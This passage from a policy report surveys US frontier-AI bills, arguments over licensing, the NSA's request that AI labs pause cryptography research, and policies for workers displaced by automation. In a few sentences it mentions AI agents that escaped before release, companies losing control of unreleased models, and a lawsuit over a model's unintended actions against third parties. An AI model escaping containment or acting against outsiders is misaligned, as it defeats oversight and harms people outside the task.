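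Two weeks before the pledge, a coalition of campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had written to the Senate asking for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Their letter said that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. They also asked Congress to leave stronger state laws in place.

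### Three bills before Congress

The federal proposals became stricter and left more power to the states in the second half of 2026. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock thought that the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that the override made it worse than no bill.

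*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the two introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill defines a large developer by how much it and its affiliates spent on AI over three years, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The states use revenue instead. Spending is probably the better test, since a well-funded start-up may train a dangerous model before it has sold anything.

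Opinions of the July bill depended largely on what people expected of auditors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praised the bill for letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model and for overriding only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that the private audit market the bill relied on would take years to build, while the override would start at once and never expire. The group also complained that developers would still decide whether to release a threatening model. The two accounts are compatible, because the bill could let the Secretary suspend a model in an emergency without requiring developers to seek permission before release.

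Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte's name is not on the new version. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced a competing bill, the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of another, the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

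| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | No binding federal standard to meet | Approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
| Power to block | Government may block a dangerous model | Government may refuse approval | Commerce Secretary may block release |
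| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and a Republican |

MONITOR is a full licensing scheme of the kind Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023. Developers would have to show that a model is safe before putting it on the market. That is difficult because testers can never list every use of a general-purpose technology. An approval could also give false comfort. Aircraft regulators can draw on a record of past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

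SAFE AI goes furthest on testing, because its evaluators would examine models both before companies use them internally and before they sell them. This would cover the stage at which the agents escaped. It would also apply, on a small scale, the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants' view that people who work inside a plant learn more than visiting inspectors. The risk is that the evaluators come to share the company's outlook or leave to work for it.

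The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In a case like Hugging Face's, the victim would not need to argue that the developer is responsible for its model's actions. Like other liability rules, the rule would do less about a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, and nothing for someone who loses a job to a model that works properly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

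SAFE AI is also the only one of the three that would restrict research directly. The government could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Enforcing such bounds requires a way to measure capability, and AI has no unit as good as the kilograms of plutonium used by the IAEA. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate but argued, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model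 capable and is easy to game.

Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's timetable its greatest weakness. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the standards would apply from September 2028. By comparison, Anthropic went from a restricted model to a general release of the same class in two months.

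The delay partly reflects a shortage of people and methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal rules, finds that a pre-release check would be binding only to the extent that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep up. OpenAI's plan assumes a new industry of private assessors, but the institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine. The shortage is also visible in where contributors to the Carnegie report have gone since working on it. One author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

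Companies are lobbying over the details. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. This is a hostile reading by a journalist who favours strict rules, but it complicates the common claim that large AI companies want heavy regulation to keep out small ones, since at least one large company asked for a gentler bill when offered a fairly demanding one.

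None of the three bills is law. Trump opposes federal legislation, and in September House Speaker Mike Johnson said events had made an earlier set of congressional principles obsolete. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a vote, but Trump could still veto the bills.

### The light-touch case

Jennifer Huddleston and her colleagues at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argue that most of this is unnecessary because AI is a general tool. Fraud, discrimination, hacking and the sale of defective products are already illegal, whatever software the offender uses. Where a real gap appears, legislators can close it with a narrow rule about that harm. In their view, legislators who write broad rules about the technology have to guess at harms that may never happen, and the rules keep some products from being made, a loss that is hard to see.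 The burden falls most heavily on small firms without compliance departments. Their favourite precedent is the internet, which the United States left largely to private initiative in the 1990s and which American companies came to lead.

The Hugging Face lawsuit gives this argument some support, since the plaintiffs rely mainly on an existing computer-crime law. If they win, developers will have a strong reason to improve containment even without a new agency. But people can sue only if they know that something happened, and most of what the public knows about the escapes came from the companies. Courts also act only after the harm is done, and defendants can't pay for the largest harms, which is why Congress created special insurance for nuclear reactors in 1957.

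The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a middle position that partly answers this objection. It supports the state laws, arguing that compulsory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute opposes official approval of models but can accept reporting because it leaves the release decision with the company. Free-market groups and the Senate coalition thus both accept that the public should know what companies test, but they disagree about whether officials may act on that information before release.

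### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against licensing on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say that restricting who may have powerful models, which they call nonproliferation, makes society more fragile, and they do not assume that AI is harmless.

They argue that the knowledge needed to build a model spreads quickly and the cost of a given ability falls, so a restriction has to become steadily more intrusive to keep working. While it works, a few companies supply everyone, and one flaw in one model can cause trouble everywhere at once. They expect the restriction to fail, leaving society to face the dangerous ability without having practised defending against it. They think it wiser to assume that attackers will get capable models and to strengthen whatever they would attack.

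They also think that a model is the wrong place to stop misuse, because it lacks the context. An honest business or a fraudster could ask for the same polite email telling a customer that an invoice is overdue, and no amount of training would enable the model to distinguish them. The email provider can see that the sender has written to 40,000 strangers that morning, and the bank can see where the money goes. Defences at the email provider and the bank also work against fraudsters who write their own emails. For biological weapons, the equivalent is screening DNA orders, which works whether the customer learned the recipe from a model or a textbook.

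This argument is strong for ordinary crime but weaker where defences take years to build or cannot be repaired in time, as with a new virus. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected institutions to adopt AI over decades, which would leave time to adapt. But slow adoption may weaken security, because a criminal with a subscription can start using AI before a hospital has the approvals, training and budget to change its software. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, so hospitals have less time than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed.

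Project Glasswing suggests that the two strategies can reinforce each other. Anthropic temporarily restricted Mythos and used the delay to make other people's software harder to attack. This resembles Drexler's plan for buying time, though the danger was much smaller and the delay lasted only weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a short head start for defenders, but they would object to a permanent licence that made everyone depend on a few companies' restraint. They also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so SB 53 fits their programme fairly well, while MONITOR does not.

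### Cryptography: the research itself

Laws on disclosure and release do not stop anyone from making discoveries. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to slow discovery by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models found. Hashim and colleagues note that the agency also urged immediate action to upgrade cryptographic standards.

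The companies answered on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The NSA faced a similar dispute over cryptography research in the 1970s. In 1977 one of its employees warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing work on cryptography might break export law. Three MIT researchers had offered to mail a paper on their new cipher, now called RSA, to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, but they delayed the mailing for months while the university took legal advice. In 1978 the US government put secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications, then withdrew them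 after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a calmer arrangement. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group of academics, which recommended the next year that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA for comment. The agency could ask for changes, but the author could refuse. One member, George Davida, who had been the target of one of the secrecy orders, dissented. Many authors took part, and the agency objected to few papers.

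Voluntary review did little harm, but it could not keep a paper secret if someone wanted to release it. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Somebody passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, who posted it on the internet. Export controls had the force of law and did more harm, because ciphers weakened to comply with them remained in use long after the government relaxed the rules in 2000. The controls also restricted research. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish the source code of a cipher. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that this requirement violated his freedom of speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

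The case for a pause is stronger now than it was in 1977. Most of the work that worried the NSA then was about making codes, which protects people. Finding a way to break a code already in use helps attackers at once, and replacing the code is slow. In 2024 the American government published its first standards for encryption that can resist quantum computers, and it has set 2035 as the target for switching. Switching won't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded and will read when it learns how. The NSA would also have fewer parties to persuade, since in 2026 it could make its request to two companies rather than to the scattered profession it faced in 1980.

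Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who shared the Turing Award, opposes slowing down. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues for careful disclosure but says that no one can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If another government's models find the same weakness, an American pause will only have delayed the repair. The NSA is also a poor judge of how long a weakness should stay secret, because a spy agency gains from a weakness that only it knows about, while the public gains from a repair. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and licensed reactors.

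The companies have continued the research but restricted the details. This resembles the American biosecurity board's plan for the bird-flu papers, which failed because officials had no way to get the details to those who needed them. In cryptography, a company can partly avoid this problem by decoding messages that sceptics have chosen, which proves that it has broken a cipher without revealing its method. Users would then know that they had to switch, but anyone trying to find the attack would also learn that it exists, which is a useful hint.

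## Economic disruption, 1962–2026: what has been tried and why safety rules omit it

A frontier model could meet every safety requirement in California, New York and the European Union and still put thousands of people out of work. For example, a customer-service program that invents refund policies may fail a safety test, so the human agents keep their jobs until a corrected version passes and replaces them.

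The people who lose income to a new technology are often not its users. An illustrator whose publisher switches to generated pictures has bought nothing, agreed to no terms and suffered no injury that a court would recognise. The legal principle dates back to at least 1410, when two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a newcomer whose competition had cut the fee for a pupil from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The English judges held that honest competition was no legal wrong, however much the plaintiffs lost. The rule makes sense because it let parents pay less and stops established businesses from blocking better ones, but it leaves those who lose income without compensation.

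American regulators also often lack the authority to act on social concerns, as Marchant and colleagues found. Safety rules do sometimes protect jobs, but clumsily. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 because of the fire risk. Every other state now lets drivers fill their own tanks, and New Jersey's ban survives partly because it keeps attendants employed. Drivers pay more for petrol as a result, and nobody has had to show that the ban is a good way to help attendants.

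### Retraining, public jobs and an income floor

Congress held hearings on automation in 1955 and 1960. Most witnesses denied that machines would do lasting harm to employment. Walter Buckingham of the Georgia Institute of Technology said the effect was hard to see: "the worker displaced is not fired. He is the one who is not hired" (Kremen, *MDTA*). Some employers paid for retraining themselves. In 1959 the Armour meat company set up an automation fund, financed by a levy on its own shipments up to a total of $500,000.

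The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 made retraining a federal responsibility. *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training* (Mullin, 2022) reports that unemployed workers could get up to 52 weeks of training, and that the Labor Department had to forecast which occupations would run short of workers. Men mostly trained as machinists, mechanics and welders, and women for clerical work. As unemployment fell below 4 percent later in the decade, the programme shifted its focus from displaced workers to people who had never had steady jobs. Its successors have changed name and purpose several times. In the decade to 2022, the United States spent about 0.1 percent of national income on employment and training, down from more than 0.4 percent in the late 1970s.

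In 1964 Congress also created a commission on automation, whose members included Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, 1966), argued that technology helped determine who lost a job, but total spending in the economy determined how many people stayed unemployed and for how long. Output per hour had grown by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent before, and the labour force was growing too. Demand therefore had to grow unusually fast to keep everyone in work.

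The commission pictured the labour market as a queue. Tax cuts and public spending would help the people at the front, whom employers already wanted to hire. For those at the back, it proposed that the government become the employer of last resort, starting with about 500,000 public jobs at a cost of $2 billion, or $4,000 per job. It estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other services could use 5.3 million people with fairly low skills.

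For people who could not work, the commission recommended an income floor and asked Congress to study a "negative income tax", under which the Treasury pays families whose earnings are too low to tax. Welfare at the time generally fell by a dollar for every dollar a family earned. If a negative income tax had a $3,000 floor and reduced the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned, for example, a family that earned $2,000 would lose $1,000 of benefit and end up with $4,000. The commission estimated that the various schemes would cost between $2 billion and more than $20 billion a year.

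Unemployment had fallen from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent by the time the report came out, and much of the urgency had gone. President Nixon's plan for a guaranteed family income passed the House in 1970 but not the Senate. Congress paid for many public jobs from 1973, but local governments used some of the money for staff they would have hired anyway. Congress ended most of the program in 1982.

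The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in his introduction that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down the rate of technological advancement". Both union leaders and executives signed the report. Most American proposals since then have also called for accepting the technology and helping the people who lose by it. The commission said that technology eliminates jobs, not work. Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, judges that this was right about the 1960s but notes that economists disagree about whether it will stay true.

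### Proving what cost you your job

The longest American attempt to help such people was for job losses caused by trade rather than machines. President Kennedy wanted lower tariffs, and in 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for workers who lost their jobs to imports. It offered retraining, moving expenses and weekly payments that, together with unemployment insurance, could reach 75 percent of a worker's old wage.

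Workers had to prove that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their layoff. They filed 26 applications in roughly the first six years, and the government approved none of them (Leibenluft, 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). Congress loosened the test in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then applied the rules more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years.

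Trade Adjustment Assistance, which unions had long called "burial insurance", was far too small for the surge in Chinese imports after 2000. Leibenluft cites an estimate that the surge eliminated up to 2 million American jobs by the middle of the decade. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

TAA's authorisation lapsed on 1 July 2022, and the U.S. Department of Labor immediately had to stop deciding petitions. People kept applying, and a government fact sheet, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024), counts 995 petitions, covering 150,058 workers, that the department could not investigate. Workers certified before the lapse can still collect benefits. In March 2026, twenty House Democrats introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (U.S. Congress,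 2026) to revive the programme, and the House sent it to committee.

A similar programme for AI would find it harder to establish why a worker lost a job, because nobody records the tasks a company hands to a model the way customs officers record imports. Leibenluft therefore recommends better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for particular shocks. It would also be odd to give more help to a lawyer who lost a job to AI than to a cleaner who lost one to a recession.

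### Did the help work?

TAA had a poor reputation among economists for decades, mainly because its participants seemed to do no better than non-participants. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), the largest official evaluation, compared participants from 26 states with similar manufacturing workers from the same areas who had claimed ordinary unemployment insurance in 2005 and 2006. About 66 percent of participants had some training, compared with 27 percent of the others. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in training, compared with 6 weeks for the others.

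Participants earned less while they were studying, and in the fourth year after losing their jobs they still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. Only 37 percent of those who had trained for an occupation were working in it that year. The fourth-year earnings gap disappeared when the researchers compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits. They estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites the evaluation as a reason to let the programme expire.

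D'Amico and Schochet (2012) are more careful in their summary of the project, *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*. They note that many participants finished training during the Great Recession, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work before it, and that the two groups may also have differed in ways the data did not show. They add that if TAA made free trade even slightly easier to enact, its benefits would exceed its costs.

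Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided the second problem. The Labor Department assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved many more than others, so workers from the same industry could have different chances of getting help for reasons unrelated to their abilities. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers in census records covering 20 years. Those who got help gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training but had earned about $50,000 more after ten years. Their annual advantage had disappeared by then, except in states where training lasted longer.

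| Study | Who it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schochet and colleagues | Participants and matched claimants of unemployment insurance | $3,300 lower earnings in the fourth year |
| Hyman | Workers with lenient and strict investigators | About $50,000 higher earnings over ten years |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found that training was expensive at first, so a four-year study counts most of the cost but only some of the benefit. Hyman's design better separates the effect of help from the kind of person who seeks it, so the claim that retraining simply failed looks wrong. But he puts the return on the programme's cost at only 0 to 9.1 percent a year, which he considers a lower bound, and leaves open whether the results would hold for automation. They might not, because automation could also eliminate the new occupation within a decade, which a welder who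 retrained in 2003 had little reason to fear.

### Wage insurance

Training often makes little sense for someone close to retirement, so from 2002 TAA offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year and reach the maximum after two years.

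Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and just below the age limit of 50. Because turning 50 might affect work and earnings for other reasons, they made the same comparison among workers whose petitions had failed. According to NBER's summary of the paper, also titled *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years and earned over $18,000 more across four years, a gain of 26 percent. They found work about three months sooner. Savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue together more than covered the government's cost.

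Critics worry that wage insurance pushes people into bad jobs and lets employers offer less. The earnings figures are evidence against much of this, since a bad match should have lowered earnings within four years. It is harder to know what would happen if millions of people had the insurance at once. In a small programme, someone who finds work three months sooner might be taking a vacancy that another unemployed person would have filled, and researchers can't detect this by comparing individuals. If AI reduced the number of vacancies, wage insurance would mostly change who filled them.

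### Counting the layoffs

The least demanding proposal is to make employers report when AI has replaced workers. Since 1988, American employers with at least 100 workers have generally had to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs and plant closures. In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to its notice form for employers to mark if automation caused the layoffs, but no company ticked it during most of the first year.

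In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report every quarter how many jobs they had cut because of AI. Companies would also have to report vacancies they had decided not to fill, so the reports would cover Buckingham's worker who is never hired.

Employers have reasons to answer dishonestly in both directions. A company that fears bad publicity will blame the economy, and one that wants to impress investors may credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway. Even an honest manager may not know the cause if sales fell in the same year the software arrived. Regulators could reduce the problem by asking for facts, such as which tasks a team did before and after it adopted a tool, instead of motives. That would make the reports more useful as statistics, but it would not help the workers they cover unless Congress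 also paid for some form of assistance.

### Taxing machines, or owning a share of them

Most tools for helping workers cost money, and governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that AI companies pay the government perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model. At that rate, a company with annual sales of $50 billion would pay $1.5 billion a year. Split among 1.5 million people, that would be $1,000 each, far less than a lost salary.

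A tax on computation or on AI sales also falls on every use alike, so a hospital that finds tumours earlier would pay the same rate as a company that dismisses its typists. Data centres could also move to countries without the tax, though supporters can reply that it could be charged where the customer is, as value-added tax is. They can answer the first objection by pointing out that the present tax system is not neutral either. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that American taxes took 25.5 to 33.5 percent of the return to labour but only about 5 percent of the return to equipment and software. An employer could therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that was no better. This is a good argument for taxing labour and machines more equally, but not for a special tax on AI. South Korea took a small step towards equal taxation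 in 2017, when it reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation.

Public ownership would give people a direct share of the profits. Alaska has put some of its oil income into a fund since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. An AI fund could hold shares in the companies that make models and chips. If it bought them at the market price, that price would already reflect investors' expectations, and the public would gain only if AI did better than expected. But people may need the money most in that case, so the shares would work as a kind of insurance against falling wages.

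The more serious difficulty is that a government with a large stake in an AI company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. An independent fund with non-voting shares in many companies would reduce the temptation to regulate leniently, but ministers counting on the fund's dividend would still have some incentive to protect it.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a voluntary alternative in which AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous profits they earned. They would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The share would depend on the size of the profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket.

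O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars:

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
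| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away 9.8 percent of its profit. Under the schedule, companies on today's scale would owe much less. In a world economy of about $120 trillion, a company with $500 billion in profit, far more than any made in 2025, would owe 1 percent of the $380 billion above the first threshold. That is $3.8 billion, or less than 1 percent of its profit.

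The early cost is deliberately low. Assuming a 1 percent chance of such a windfall, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost of signing at about $650 million in 2010 dollars, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They think this would let directors sign without breaching their duty to shareholders.

They accept that taxation might be better overall, but a tax needs a political majority, while the clause needs only a company's consent. The clause could also send money abroad, which most taxes do not. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise treats the clause as a compromise, because taxes may be too weak if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits.

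A company might hide its profits or break its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that careful drafting can close loopholes, but concede that it can't stop a company determined to ignore the contract. Companies may also renegotiate, as OpenAI's history suggests. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. In 2025, before anyone had reached the cap, OpenAI removed it, and the non-profit got about 26 percent of the company instead. That stake may prove worth more or less than the original promise.

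The clause would also fail to cover much disruption. If many companies sell AI cheaply, their customers will get most of the gains, and millions of workers could lose their jobs without any developer making a windfall.

### Proposals and laws in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have been willing to discuss taxes on themselves. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, which lists policy ideas that the company did not formally endorse. They include taxes on computation and a version of TAA for automation if disruption is moderate, and public investment funds with stakes in AI if it is severe. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and trials of a shorter working week, also without making any commitments.

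In an October 2025 report, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff called for a tax on robots and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, paid for by AI companies, for training and energy infrastructure. That October, the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asked for stronger bargaining rights over new technology.

| Measure | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
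| Quarterly reports of jobs lost to AI | Hawley and Warner | Bill |
| Revival of TAA | House Democrats | Bill |
| Taxes on AI or robots | Amodei, Sanders | Proposal |
| Public fund with stakes in AI | OpenAI; on Anthropic's list | Proposal |
| Automation box on layoff notices | New York State | In use |
| Grants for short training courses | Congress | Law since July 2025 |

Since July 2026, the law on short courses, which is not specific to AI, has let low-income students use federal Pell Grants for job training as short as 8 weeks. Hyman found that the gains faded where training was short, which is a reason for caution here.

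Some of the firmest limits on automation come from union contracts. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year agreement in February 2025 that keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and requires both sides to agree on staffing before a port brings in partly automated machines. The dockworkers could get these terms because a strike would have closed the ports, a power that an illustrator who works alone does not have.

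### What the labour market shows in 2026

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people companies never hired, much as Buckingham told Congress. The report names AI as a possible cause.

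The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million gap depends on a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. If about 70 million people do white-collar work, a trend line too steep by 0.3 percentage points a year would produce a gap of that size in seven years even if AI had no effect. The timing also weakens the case for AI as the cause, because the decline began five months after ChatGPT came out, before most companies had done much with it, and just after a sharp rise in interest rates had ended a hiring boom. AI may well explain more of the later losses than the early ones, but the total is not enough to determine how much.

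Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford came closer to isolating AI's effect on employment in 2025 by using payroll records. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. They compared workers within the same companies, so a general slump at an employer cannot explain the difference. Another shock to the same occupations still could, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many programmers during the pandemic.

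The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that adopting chatbots had almost no effect on workers' pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024, linked the answers to official records, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. This is strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots in Denmark, but little evidence about 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An average can also hide losses among beginners, and the study could not count jobs that employers everywhere had stopped advertising.

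Call centres should be among the first places to show an effect on employment, since chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide, after growing for more than a decade, had fallen 5.3 percent from its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the United States, the number of customer-service representatives fell 3.7 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures quoted by the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). In the magazine's view, the real fall is larger.

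Overseas call-centre employment is still rising fast, however, according to *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026). The Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, though they also do other office work for foreign clients. Employment can grow in the Philippines while it falls worldwide, especially if companies move the remaining work to cheaper countries. In that case, offshoring, not AI, would explain some of the losses in rich countries. Revelio's figures show that the decline began when the chatbots arrived, but they can't be used to separate losses caused by AI from those caused by offshoring.

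Revelio also found that half of the workers who left call centres in middle-income countries moved into other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. If Congress revived American wage insurance, it would cover part of such a loss for older workers in the United States, but not for workers in these countries.
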